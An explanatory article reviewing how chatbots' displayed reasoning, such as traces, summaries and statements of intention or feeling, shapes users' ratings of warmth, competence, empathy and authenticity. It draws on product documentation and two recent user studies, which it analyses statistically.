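# How a Chatbot's Displayed Reasoning Affects Whether People See It as Warm, Competent and Authentic

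## What does a chatbot show when it displays its thinking?

Displayed thinking is any text or signal that a chatbot's interface presents as the process of working out a reply. It can be several paragraphs of step-by-step reasoning, a sentence about what the chatbot intends to do, or a single word beside a moving icon. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that generate text a fragment at a time. Since late 2024, the companies behind these chatbots have released models that generate working text before the answer, and many interfaces show users some version of it.

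The companies recommend this feature mainly for hard problems, such as mathematical proofs and programming. But people also talk to chatbots about their quarrels, worries and bad habits, and in those conversations displayed thinking can work as self-presentation. It may make the chatbot seem kinder or more expert than its advice alone would, or it may come across as phoney. Researchers have only recently begun to test these effects directly, mostly in short online studies.

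### Five kinds of display

The fullest display is the raw reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text a model generates before its final answer. A language model generates each new fragment from all the text before it, so the trace becomes part of the input for the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes the trace's practical purpose as giving the model extra room for intermediate computation. A developer's blog post, *what is reasoning* (2026), notes that the raw traces of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can be long and confusing.

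A reasoning summary is a shortened or rewritten version of a trace, usually written by a second model. A status label is just a word or two; Lack and colleagues give "reflecting", "planning", "analysing" and "evaluating" as examples.

Other displays describe the chatbot rather than the problem. Some state its values or intentions. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested such statements and describes them as increasingly common in commercial products. Other displays attribute an emotion to the chatbot. The paper's review of earlier work includes a mental health chatbot that showed short lines such as "That makes me sad" near the input field, where a typing indicator would normally appear.

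Suppose a user writes: "My sister hasn't spoken to me since I missed her wedding rehearsal. I want to apologise but I keep deleting the message." This message and the displays below are invented. The chatbot could give the same advice after each display.

| Display | What the user might see |
|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | "User missed sister's wedding rehearsal, sister not talking. Wants to apologise, keeps deleting drafts. Afraid of wording it wrong? Could write a draft for them. Wait, they didn't ask for one. But 'keep deleting' suggests they're stuck on wording. Developer instructions say under 100 words. Short draft, no excuses, then one line on timing." |
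| Reasoning summary | "**Helping with an apology.** The user is struggling to word a message to their sister. I'm considering a short draft that admits the mistake without making excuses." |
| Status label | "Analysing…" |
| Statement of values or intentions | "I aim to support the user without judgement and to treat this family conflict with care." |
| Statement of inner feeling | "It makes me sad to read this." |

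Real displays mix these types of content. OpenAI's developer guide includes a sample reasoning summary for a question about the capital of France. Most of the sample concerns Paris, but it also contains the sentence "I'll aim to focus on delivering a clear and direct answer", which states an intention. A summary of reasoning about a personal problem could contain several such sentences, and a reader might respond more to them than to the logic.

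The displays also differ in whom they address. Traces and summaries often refer to "the user" in the third person, as if the person reading them were absent. Cox and colleagues instructed the model to write their statements this way, with "I" for the chatbot and "the user" for the participant. A line such as "That makes me sad" reads as a direct reaction to the person's message.

### What the main products show in late 2026

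OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the raw traces. OpenAI tells developers that it does not expose raw reasoning and returns a summary only when a developer requests one. Google describes the "thought summaries" in its developer guide as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. The most detailed account is *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use the Claude models. No setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and the model that does the reasoning never receives that summary. Newer Claude models return no thinking text by default, so developers have to switch the summary on. Anthropic is also testing a setting that hides the reasoning but returns the short progress updates some models write while they use tools.

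Each product's developer chooses what to display, so two chatbots that use the same model can look quite different. One may show a running summary of its reasoning while the other only pauses.

The public descriptions of the companies' own apps are somewhat older. Anthropic's *Using extended thinking*, a help page for the Claude app from the period of the Claude 4 models, describes a "Thinking" indicator with a timer and an expandable section above the reply. Occasionally the text there breaks off with a notice that the rest is unavailable, because Anthropic's safety systems have flagged the material. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) describes a summariser model in ChatGPT that reviews the trace and blocks harmful content. The Gemini app also showed summaries in 2025, as a Google employee explained in *Massive Regression*, a thread on the company's developer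 forum.

Companies have more than once changed how much of a chatbot's reasoning they show. In February 2025 OpenAI began to show users of its o3-mini model more of the reasoning, though still not all of it, according to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). Anthropic was more open for a time. A commenter in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* quotes Anthropic's technical report on the Claude 4 models, in which the company wrote that only about 5% of thought processes were long enough to trigger summarisation and that users saw the rest in full. A study that used Claude's displayed thinking in mid-2025 would therefore have tested something different from what Claude shows now.

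The companies give several reasons for withholding traces. A rival can train its own model on another model's reasoning, a practice called distillation. In its 2026 help page *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic says that it encrypts traces to prevent this, and that a model built by unauthorised copying may acquire the capabilities without the safeguards. Traces can also contain private information, and OpenAI warns developers that a raw trace may include harmful material or reveal instructions they meant to keep from users, like the word limit in the invented trace above. Withholding traces can also let a reply start sooner, because the server does not have to send the thinking text first.

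A simpler reason is that few people read the text. The Google employee in *Massive Regression* said that only a "very small" share of Gemini app users read it or ever will. In 2026 an Anthropic employee, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, gave the same reason for hiding thinking in Claude Code, the company's programming tool: "most people don't look at it".

Anthropic recommends that users expand the thinking section for learning and for checking how Claude reached its conclusion. In a post that Mezha.Media reproduced, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalled that watching the reasoning live was usually the "aha" moment for people who saw an early model before its release. None of these reasons has to do with warmth or empathy, so if a reasoning summary makes a chatbot seem caring, that is probably a side effect.

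Few people read the thinking text, which also affects how far experimental results apply to ordinary use. Cox and colleagues displayed the text in a panel for five seconds before the advice appeared, so participants had little else to look at. In the Claude app, according to its help page, users had to click to see more than a timer.

### Whether the text reflects the computation

Faithfulness is the degree to which displayed reasoning reflects what produced the answer. A model may generate plausible steps while other factors determine its answer, and Lack and colleagues cite several studies in which traces did not reliably represent the process behind the output. A summary can also depart from the trace, because a second model has shortened it and may have removed parts. In the invented example, the summary omits the word limit, although that limit would have shaped the reply. A status label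 indicates only that some processing is under way, so faithfulness barely applies to it. Statements of feeling are harder to assess, because there is no agreed way to check whether anything in the model corresponds to "sad".

Some of the thinking displayed in experiments does not come from the process that produced the answer. Cox and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, write a sentence or two about the chatbot's values using one prompt and the advice using another. The advice prompt was identical for every group, including the group that saw no thinking, so the displayed thinking had no part in producing the advice. The mental health chatbot with the line "That makes me sad" similarly had a secondary channel for its reflections, separate from its messages.

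This design is sensible because, if the thinking text had shaped the advice, the researchers could not have told whether a higher rating came from the text itself or from better advice. But such a study measures only how people respond to certain words in a thinking panel, not how they would respond to the genuine trace of a model working on their problem or to an honest summary of one.

### The judgements that researchers study

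In research on social perception in the 2000s, Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and their colleagues argued that people judge others by their warmth and competence. People see someone as warm if they think that person has good intentions towards them, and as competent if they think the person can carry those intentions out. Americans in this research tended to describe elderly people as warm but not very competent, and rich people as competent but cold. Displayed reasoning might likewise make a chatbot seem warmer without making it seem more competent, or the reverse. Cox and colleagues measured warmth by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 7, their agreement with "The chatbot was warm" and "The chatbot was good-natured". They measured competence the same way, using "competent" and "capable". These ratings record impressions, so a participant can rate a chatbot as good-natured without believing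 that it has intentions.

Perceived authenticity is the judgement that what a chatbot expresses is sincere and fits what it is. A person's condolences seem inauthentic when the listener suspects that the speaker does not mean them. A chatbot's condolences can also seem inauthentic because the reader may doubt that a program can be sorry. Authenticity is separate from warmth, because a reader can recognise a message as friendly and still think it fake. The evidence on authenticity is also weaker, because the questionnaire that Cox and colleagues used had ratings for warmth, competence, respect and empathy but none for authenticity. Words such as "inauthentic" came up in participants' open comments.

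In most of these studies, trust is what people report when researchers ask whether they trust a system, and reliance is whether they follow its advice in their own decisions. People may say they trust a chatbot but ignore its suggestion, or follow a suggestion they distrust because they don't have a better one. A study that only asks people how willing they are to take advice therefore measures a stated intention rather than reliance. More trust is also not always better. In a loan approval task that Cox and colleagues cite, He and colleagues found that dialogue-style explanations increased people's trust and understanding but also their over-reliance, meaning that they followed the system when they should not have.

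Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities such as feelings, intentions or understanding to a machine, and it comes in degrees. Someone who says a chatbot "is thinking" may be using a convenient shorthand, as when people say a computer is "waking up", or may believe that it understands them. Reasoning displays can encourage either because they use "I" and include apparent second thoughts. Lack and colleagues argue that this form misleads users about what the system is.

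### The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale

Cox and colleagues measured empathy with the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale. Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, developed it because most earlier researchers had reworded questionnaires about human empathy. They started with expert interviews and 100 candidate statements, which they narrowed to 38. They then had 324 people use these to rate imagined encounters with technology, some empathic and some not. After factor analysis, which finds groups of statements people tend to answer alike, ten statements remained in two groups. A further 396 people took part in the validation.

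Participants answer each statement with a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Six statements make up the part called emotional responsiveness, among them "The system considered my mental state", "The system expressed emotions" and "The system showed interest in me". Four make up understanding and trust: three on whether the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and "I trusted the system". If E1 to E6 are the answers in the first part and U1 to U4 those in the second, the scores are:

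- Emotional responsiveness (ER) = (E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 + E5 + E6) / 6
- Understanding and trust (UT) = (U1 + U2 + U3 + U4) / 4
- Total PETS = 0.6 × ER + 0.4 × UT

Each part is weighted by its share of the ten statements, six for emotional responsiveness and four for understanding and trust, so the total is the average of all ten answers. One group in the experiment by Cox and colleagues averaged 49.10 on emotional responsiveness and 65.36 on understanding and trust, which gives 0.6 × 49.10 + 0.4 × 65.36 = 55.60. The published total, 55.61, differs only because of rounding.

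Chatbots with different strengths can get the same total score. One that scores 60 for emotional responsiveness and 40 for understanding and trust gets a total of 52, and so does one that scores 40 and 70. Users would presumably describe the first as sympathetic but a little obtuse and the second as sharp but cool. The two parts are more informative than the total for studying displayed thinking, because one style of text may affect feelings and another may affect confidence.

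One of the ten PETS statements is "The system expressed emotions", so a display that contains an emotional sentence is likely to score higher on empathy almost by definition. None of the statements is about whether the emotion seemed genuine. A participant could give a chatbot a high score and still think its sympathy was fake, so PETS cannot replace a measure of authenticity.

Three of the four statements in the second part are about understanding, and only one is about trust. The trust statement also fitted the group less closely than the others, with a loading (a measure of fit that normally runs from 0 to 1) of 0.60 against 0.81 to 0.94. When Schmidmaier and colleagues compared this part with an established questionnaire on trust in automated systems, it correlated at only 0.30 with the half about the system's performance and at about zero with the half about understanding the system.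 They had hoped for weak correlations, which would suggest that PETS measures something distinct. But a rise in "understanding and trust" may therefore mean that users felt better understood, with little change in whether they would depend on the system.

PETS is less clearly distinct from anthropomorphism. One statistical test indicated a marginal problem in separating it from a standard anthropomorphism questionnaire. A follow-up analysis put the correlations at about 0.35 and 0.33, low enough for the team to treat the two as mostly independent. The team also acknowledges that all ten statements are positive, which may raise scores, and that participants judged recorded scenarios without using a system themselves.

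Scores may also not be directly comparable across languages. Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, tested a Chinese version on 400 people across a Chinese and an English sample. Both samples rated empathic systems equivalently, but the Chinese participants rated non-empathic systems substantially higher than the English sample did. The gap between a chatbot with an empathic display and one without might therefore be smaller in China than in the United States, where Cox and colleagues recruited all their participants.

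## Does visible thinking make a chatbot seem warmer or more competent?

In the most direct test so far, people rated a chatbot as warmer when it displayed a supportive statement of its intentions before giving advice. A statement about expertise raised ratings of understanding and trust. Neither statement significantly raised ratings of competence. These results come from a fairly small study of very short exchanges, published by Cox and colleagues in January 2026.

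### How the experiment worked

Cox and colleagues recruited 247 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded 13 who had not followed the instructions or had typed implausibly fast. The remaining 234 had an average age of 45, included almost equal numbers of men and women, and had each already completed more than 150 tasks on the site. Participants received £1.50 for a session of nine or ten minutes.

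One group of 77 people saw emotionally supportive thinking, which stressed empathy. Another 80 saw expertise-focused thinking, which stressed reliable knowledge. The remaining 77, the control group, saw no thinking.

Participants used the chatbot twice. In one exchange they described a habit they wanted to improve, such as their diet or sleep schedule, and in the other a recent situation that had brought up a difficult feeling, such as stress at work or an argument. They chose the topics themselves, and half started with the habit. The researchers could therefore compare each person's ratings for the two kinds of problem, but had to compare different people to measure the effect of visible thinking.

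The web page imitated ChatGPT, with "What's on your mind?" above the message box. When someone in either thinking group sent a message, a panel displayed the thinking for five seconds beside an animation. Then "Done" appeared next to the thinking, and the advice followed below in a separate bubble. The control group got the advice without the panel or the five-second wait. Participants could not reply to the advice.

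GPT-4o wrote both the thinking and the advice. The researchers had tried newer models, including GPT-5, but found them too slow for a smooth conversation. For the thinking, they prompted GPT-4o to write one or two sentences about the chatbot's "values and intentions". The emotional version of the prompt added that responses would be "empathetic, validating, and non-judgmental". The expertise version called for "reliable knowledge and expert guidance" and ruled out empathy and reassurance. The researchers added that exclusion after some expertise statements in a pilot test sounded kind. They did not rule out claims of expertise in the emotional version.

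One participant in the emotional group wrote about feeling overwhelmed by too many tasks. The panel displayed "I aim to provide the user with a safe and supportive environment", followed by a promise of validation and calm. The advice was to break the tasks into smaller steps, use a priority list or planner, and take breaks. In the expertise group, one participant felt guilty about spending too little time with their parents. The panel displayed a promise of guidance "relying on evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The advice was to set a regular time each week for calls or visits.

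The same advice prompt for all three groups instructed GPT-4o to give a solution in one or two sentences, with no follow-up questions. The advice still varied from person to person because GPT-4o does not produce the same text every time.

The advice was also rather brusque. In the example about too many tasks, the thinking was 44 words long and the advice was 38, and all of the sympathy was in the thinking. Many commercial chatbots already include some sympathy in their replies, so a supportive thinking panel might make less difference for them.

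### What the ratings show

After each exchange, participants completed PETS, the empathy questionnaire with sliders from 0 to 100. They also rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on warmth, competence and respect, and on whether they would want to talk to it again about this kind of problem. The table shows each group's average over both problems, with the standard deviation (how widely individual ratings spread) in brackets.

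| Outcome | Emotional thinking | Expertise thinking | No thinking | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.10 (29.9) | 39.17 (28.5) | 35.21 (26.2) | 0.003 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.36 (26.6) | 71.62 (23.3) | 61.72 (29.2) | 0.040 |
| Total PETS (0–100) | 55.61 (26.9) | 52.15 (23.0) | 45.81 (24.9) | about 0.03 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 (1.6) | 4.22 (1.6) | 4.01 (1.5) | 0.009 |
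| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 (1.4) | 5.58 (1.2) | 5.19 (1.5) | 0.143 |
| Respect (1–7) | 5.51 (1.4) | 5.49 (1.2) | 5.26 (1.4) | 0.389 |
| Desire to continue (1–7) | 4.36 (1.9) | 4.24 (1.8) | 3.79 (2.0) | 0.100 |

The p-value is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if the thinking had no effect. Cox and colleagues counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. Where the three groups differed significantly, the researchers compared them in pairs, correcting for multiple comparisons.

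Each style of displayed thinking had its clearest effect on the ratings most related to its wording. The chatbot scored higher with emotional thinking than with no thinking on emotional responsiveness (p = 0.003), warmth (p = 0.008) and total PETS (p = 0.027). It also scored higher on emotional responsiveness with emotional thinking than with expertise thinking, though this difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). With expertise thinking, it scored significantly higher than with no thinking only on understanding and trust (p = 0.033).

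The total PETS score partly hides this pattern because the two groups' totals look similar, even though people rated the chatbots highly for different reasons. The expertise group's total is 0.6 × 39.17 + 0.4 × 71.62 = 23.50 + 28.65 = 52.15. That is 6.34 points above the control group, and understanding and trust account for 3.96 of those points. The emotional group's total is 9.80 points above the control group, and emotional responsiveness accounts for 8.33 of those points.

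The paper probably misprints the p-value for the overall test of total PETS as 0.0033. The reported F value, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, is 3.48. For three groups and 230 degrees of freedom, the p-value is (1 + 2F/230)<sup>−115</sup>, which gives 0.032. The printed p-value is identical to the one for emotional responsiveness, where F was 5.85 and the formula does give 0.0033. The result is significant either way, but the evidence is much weaker at p = 0.032 than at p = 0.0033.

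#### How large the differences are

A gap of 14 points on a slider is hard to compare with a gap of 0.7 on a seven-point scale. Researchers often divide such a gap by the typical standard deviation within the groups, which gives a standardised effect called Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The published averages give:

- Emotional responsiveness, emotional thinking against none: 13.89 / 28.1 = 0.49
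- Warmth, emotional thinking against none: 0.70 / 1.55 = 0.45
- Understanding and trust, expertise thinking against none: 9.90 / 26.4 = 0.38

These effects are small to medium, and the ratings overlap a great deal. If the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.49 would mean that a randomly chosen person from the emotional group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The size of the 14-point gap is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 22 points, calculated from the published standard errors.

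Scores from the development of PETS give a rough idea of what these numbers mean. Schmidmaier and colleagues showed people animations of four imaginary systems. A robot that kept a board game player company and encouraged them averaged 75.5, an empathic office assistant 60.6, a plain game training app 33.0 and ordinary office software 16.3. In the later experiment, the chatbot with emotional thinking, a supportive sentence in its thinking panel, scored 55.6, below both of the systems designed to be empathic throughout. The comparison is loose, because most of the people who watched the animations lived in Europe and none of them used the systems.

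Some of these results are more secure than others. Cox and colleagues tested seven outcomes separately, and the more outcomes a study tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. A strict correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Emotional responsiveness would still be significant, but warmth (p = 0.0087) would narrowly miss the threshold, and understanding and trust (p = 0.040) would clearly miss it. That correction is harsh when outcomes overlap as much as these do, so the warmth result still deserves some weight. The understanding and trust result is the weakest, and that part of PETS is also less stable over time than emotional responsiveness. When Schmidmaier and colleagues asked 51 people to rate systems again after 12 weeks, agreement between the two ratings was 0.80 for understanding and trust and 0.96 for emotional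 responsiveness, where 1 is perfect.

Even if the effect is real, people may have felt better understood without trusting the chatbot any more. The published results give only the average of the four statements, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

#### Habits and feelings

People rated the chatbot as more emotionally responsive after discussing feelings than after discussing habits (an average of 45.4 versus 36.9), and as warmer (4.43 versus 4.20). The advice prompt was the same for both topics, so either the model wrote more gently about feelings or people read similar advice more charitably.

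Emotional thinking raised ratings about as much for problems with habits, such as drinking soda, as for problems with feelings, such as an argument. Warmth rose by 0.70 for both types, and emotional responsiveness rose by 14.3 points for habits and 13.5 for feelings. None of the statistical tests showed that the effect of the thinking depended on the type of problem, though a larger study might still find a modest difference.

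### Competence, respect and the wish to continue

Cox and colleagues found no significant differences in competence ratings, which averaged 5.29 with emotional thinking, 5.58 with expertise thinking and 5.19 with none. They still write in their introduction that expertise thinking was "seen as trustworthy and competent", and in their discussion that visible thinking can enhance perceived competence. Participants did use the word "competent" in their comments.

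The experiment leaves open whether expertise thinking has a modest effect on perceived competence or none. The expertise group's average was 0.39 points above the control group's, a standardised effect of about 0.29. A 95% confidence interval for that gap, calculated from the published F value, runs from about zero to 0.8 points. If the true gap were 0.39, a study of this size would have had less than a 50% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

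Competence might be harder to raise than warmth partly because it started higher. In the control group, which saw no thinking, the chatbot scored 5.19 out of 7 for competence but only 4.01 for warmth, almost exactly the scale's midpoint. People may already expect a chatbot to give sensible advice, so a statement about expertise would add little. The advice itself may also have held the ratings down, since the chatbot promised insights from psychological studies but then only suggested weekly phone calls.

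Ratings of respect hardly differed between the groups. The wish to talk to the chatbot again was 4.36 with emotional thinking, 4.24 with expertise thinking and 3.79 with none. This pattern is consistent with visible thinking making people keener to return, but it was not significant (p = 0.100). The paper has another apparent misprint in the comparison of habits with feelings for this outcome. It reports an F value of 0.27 with a p-value of 0.268, but an F value that small would give a p-value of about 0.60. Neither p-value is close to significance, so the conclusion does not change.

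Participants gave all of these ratings within minutes of the exchange. The researchers did not check whether anyone took the advice, so it is unknown whether a warmer impression led more people to buy a planner or phone their parents.

### How participants explained their ratings

Participants also answered open questions about the chatbot. Two of the researchers labelled the answers with codes such as "feeling supported" and "trust in suggestions", then discussed and merged their codes.

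People who saw emotional thinking often wrote that they felt "supported", or that the chatbot "cared" and was "looking out" for them. For some, this affected how they took the advice. One wrote that a warmer tone "made me more willing to listen". Another described the thinking as a "preface" that helped them understand what the chatbot was trying to convey, and added: "It let me be more open with it." Supportive statements may work by changing how the advice after them sounds. A suggestion to use a priority list can sound curt by itself but considerate after a sentence about wanting to help. However, some people found the same statements patronising or fake.

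Participants in the expertise group often used the words "logical", "trustworthy" and "competent". One was more willing to follow the chatbot's advice because of its "professional nature". Another, who felt they had enough emotional trauma already, liked that an answer was "not emotionally pandering and straight to the facts" and found it more credible for that reason. But one participant who thought the chatbot was competent and logical would not necessarily want to discuss feelings with it. A chatbot can therefore seem competent without seeming warm, which may make it a poor choice for talking about an argument.

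One comment from this group is more troubling because the participant took a claim of expertise as evidence of expertise. The participant wrote that seeing the thoughts "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". The thoughts could not have affirmed this, because they played no part in producing the advice, and the advice prompt did not mention sources or evidence.

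The control group, who saw no thinking, complained most of indifference. One person wrote, "It expressed no interest in me at all", a complaint that Cox and colleagues found only in this group. Others described "stock answers". One thought the advice was good but expected to ignore it, mainly out of boredom. These comments fit the low ratings for emotional responsiveness, although the chatbot used the same advice prompt in the other groups, where participants were happier.

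The comments help explain the ratings but are weaker evidence than the ratings. Cox and colleagues describe how common a view was with words such as "many" and "several" rather than counts. Participants were also explaining ratings they had just given, so they may have borrowed words such as "interest" and "competent" from the questionnaire. People in the emotional group also used "non-judgemental", which was in the instructions for writing the thinking and probably appeared in some form on many of their screens. Only the two thinking groups answered a question about how they felt while the chatbot was "thinking", and that question may have made the display seem more important to them than it had been at the time.

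### Was it the words, the panel or the wait?

Unlike the control group, the thinking groups saw a panel and an animation, waited five seconds and read an extra sentence or two about their problem. Comparing them with the control group cannot separate the effects of these differences. The two thinking groups differed from each other only in the wording.

| Comparison | What differed | Outcomes with a significant difference |
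|---|---|---|
| Emotional thinking and none | Panel, animation, five seconds, supportive words | Emotional responsiveness, total PETS, warmth |
| Expertise thinking and none | Panel, animation, five seconds, expert words | Understanding and trust |
| Emotional and expertise thinking | Wording only | Emotional responsiveness |

The last comparison is the cleanest because both groups saw the same panel and had the same wait. The group shown supportive thinking rated the chatbot 9.9 points higher on emotional responsiveness than the group shown expertise thinking, so the panel and the wait cannot explain the whole effect on that rating. If they were enough to make a chatbot seem caring, expertise thinking should have raised the rating too, but the expertise group was only four points above the control group, a difference that was not significant. The evidence is still thin, because the p-value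 for the 9.9-point difference was 0.047, barely below the threshold.

The other results are less clearly due to wording. The emotional group rated the chatbot's warmth at 4.71 and the expertise group at 4.22, but Cox and colleagues report no significant difference between them. The two groups also did not differ significantly on understanding and trust, at 65.4 and 71.6. In each case, the style that did best scored significantly higher than no thinking, so some of the benefit could have come from seeing any thinking at all.

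The pause is one possible explanation. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, a 2026 paper on response delays, cites an experiment in which showing a message such as "Analyzing your request..." during a wait increased trust and the impression of transparency, although such a message contains no claim of kindness or expertise. In the chatbot experiment, the wait also gave people time to start reading. Most adults would need about ten seconds to read a 44-word statement, so many probably finished it after the advice had appeared.

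Part of the effect may also come from simply acknowledging the participant's problem. The thinking mentioned that problem, such as "feelings of being overwhelmed" or guilt about parents, whereas in the control group the chatbot went straight to a suggestion. A neutral line such as "The user feels guilty about rarely seeing their parents" might raise ratings of understanding and trust without mentioning empathy or expertise. Acknowledgement cannot explain all of the effect, because the emotional statements also named the problem but did not significantly raise those ratings.

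#### The same words in the reply

No participant in the experiment saw the supportive words in the reply itself. A developer who wants a warmer chatbot could begin the answer with "That sounds exhausting, and it makes sense that you're worried", and other research suggests that this approach works. In April 2026, the psychology news site PsyPost reported a study of people who shared personal details with a chatbot. They felt more connected to it when the replies themselves were supportive, and their sense that the chatbot was responsive to them largely explained the link between sharing and connection.

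A supportive thinking panel can make a brusque chatbot seem warmer, but perhaps only because it contains the sympathy that the reply lacks. Where the sympathy appears might also matter. Some people may find a kind remark more sincere when they seem to overhear it, as when the panel refers to them as "the user". Others may find it odd to read about themselves in the third person. The experiment cannot show which reaction is more common, because it never tested the same words in both the panel and the reply.

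*Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance* (Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer, 2025) reports the most closely related experiment, which also placed the additional text outside the chatbot's reply. The experiment had 188 participants and tested the mental health chatbot with lines such as "That makes me sad". These short displays increased perceived empathy. This result supports the idea that people consider such text when they judge a chatbot, although these displays expressed feelings and the later experiment's displays stated intentions.

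Testing three more groups would distinguish between most of these explanations. One would see an empty panel for five seconds, another would see a neutral description of the problem in the panel, and a third would see the supportive sentence at the start of the reply, after the same wait. If the third group rated the chatbot as warm as people who saw emotional thinking did, the panel itself would have little effect on how warm the chatbot seems.

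### Longer conversations and other users

Participants sent one message about each problem and received one reply. Cox and colleagues point out that people use chatbots this way for personal problems, and that short exchanges kept the experience consistent. But many people return to the same chatbot for weeks. By the twentieth message, they may find a promise to be supportive tiresome or stop reading it. Schmidmaier and colleagues raised a similar concern about empathy ratings in general: a system may seem highly empathic at first, but its weaknesses may show with use.

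*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) studied longer use of a chatbot that coached people to be more physically active, comparing non-empathetic, standard and empathetic versions. Some participants rated the non-empathetic version as the most empathetic. But a language model that scored 237 of the conversations gave that version significantly lower scores on all three dimensions of empathy it assessed. The researchers concluded that people still benefited from a more empathetic coach, even though they struggled to tell the versions apart. The study varied the coaching messages and did not test displayed thinking. But if people have trouble noticing differences in empathy across whole conversations, a gap in ratings after a single reply may not last. A supportive display might still affect people who no longer notice it.

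The sample also limits the results. Everyone lived in the United States, had taken part in many online studies and had signed up for a task called "Talk with a chatbot - Research Study", which would put off people who dislike chatbots. They described real problems, but they were paid to do so and had not come looking for help. Someone who turns to a chatbot after an argument with their partner might find a supportive statement more comforting, or much more irritating.

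No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Explaining Too Much?*, by Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, reports a larger, preregistered experiment on displayed reasoning. Its 559 participants saw an answer alone, a full reasoning trace before the answer, or a summary of the reasoning beside it. But they were solving logic problems like those in American law school admission tests, and the study measured how well they did and how accurately they judged their own performance. It remains untested whether a full trace or an ordinary reasoning summary would make a chatbot seem warmer to someone with a personal problem.

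## What happens when a chatbot displays feelings or beliefs of its own?

Cox and colleagues tested displays in which the chatbot promised to treat the user in a certain way. A display can also attribute a reaction to the chatbot, such as sadness at the user's news, or a belief about what the user is going through. In one experiment, very short displays of this kind modestly raised empathy ratings. There is less evidence on beliefs, and most accounts of people reading a chatbot's reasoning about their troubles come from journalists.

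### A chatbot with six-word thoughts

A person listening to a friend's troubles can nod or wince without interrupting, but a text chatbot can only reply. Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2025), in *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance*, tried to give a chatbot a similar way to react. Their mental health support chatbot, ELLMO, displayed its "inner thoughts" in a second text field near the message box.

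GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated both the thoughts and the replies from a single prompt. For each user message, it first wrote a first-person thought of at most six words that did not address the user. It then wrote a reply of two or three sentences that reflected and validated the user's feelings. The prompt included "That makes me sad" and "Feeling their uncertainty and worry" as examples of thoughts.

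When the user sent a message, the field displayed three dots. The thought then appeared one character at a time, and the reply followed in the main chat. A typical thought had 36 characters at 30 milliseconds each, a delay of about 1.1 seconds. The thought stayed on the screen until the user's next message.

The model wrote the thought before the reply, so the thought could influence the reply. The thinking that Cox and colleagues displayed had no such link to the advice. But ELLMO's thoughts were not an ordinary reasoning trace, since the model wrote them only because the prompt required a short emotional remark.

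Schmidmaier and colleagues recruited 192 people through Prolific and excluded four who failed an attention check. The remaining 188 had an average age of 35, and 163 of them lived in the European Economic Area. They screened out people with an uncontrolled mental health condition that seriously affected their daily lives. Participants talked with ELLMO for five to ten minutes about a difficult situation with another person, such as a disagreement or a problem at work. They typically sent about ten messages, so the conversations were longer than the single exchanges in the study by Cox and colleagues.

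The model generated thoughts in the same way for all participants, but the web page displayed them to only half.

### How much the ratings rose

Participants completed PETS, the empathy questionnaire, after the conversation. The table gives the median for each group of 94 people.

| Rating (0–100) | Thoughts hidden | Thoughts visible | Increase | p-value | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
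| Total PETS | 64.5 | 74.0 | 14.7% | 0.022 | 0.17 |
| Emotional responsiveness | 66.1 | 75.1 | 13.6% | 0.012 | 0.18 |
| Understanding and trust | 67.1 | 73.8 | 10.0% | 0.046 | 0.15 |

These effects are small by the usual convention, in which an r of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. Based on the published test statistics, a randomly chosen person who saw the thoughts would rate ELLMO's emotional responsiveness higher than a randomly chosen person who did not about 61% of the time. The figure for emotional thinking in the study by Cox and colleagues was close to this, at 64%. Schmidmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the practical impact may be modest.

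The headline increase of 14.7% slightly overstates the result. Total PETS is a weighted average of its two parts, yet it rose by a larger percentage than either, which can happen with medians but not with means. Weighting the gains in the two parts gives 0.6 × 9.0 + 0.4 × 6.7 = 8.1 points, an increase of about 12%.

The team did not correct for testing several outcomes. A strict correction for three tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only emotional responsiveness would meet it. Schmidmaier and colleagues argue that the consistent results across the three measures still support a real effect. That consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the total score uses the same ten answers as its two parts, and the same people gave all of them.

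Emotional responsiveness is therefore the result to rely on, although one of the six statements used to measure it, "The system expressed emotions", favours any display with emotional words. That statement alone probably does not explain the whole effect, because its rating would have had to rise by about 54 points to raise the average of all six by nine.

#### Who responded, and whether they wrote more

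Some groups of participants rated ELLMO higher than others did, whether or not they saw its thoughts. The median total rating was 73.8 for women and 65.3 for men. It was 79.5 for frequent users of mental health apps and 68.3 for others. Among people who had found their topic emotionally challenging, it was 72.4, compared with 62.5 for the rest. A history of anxiety or depression made no significant difference.

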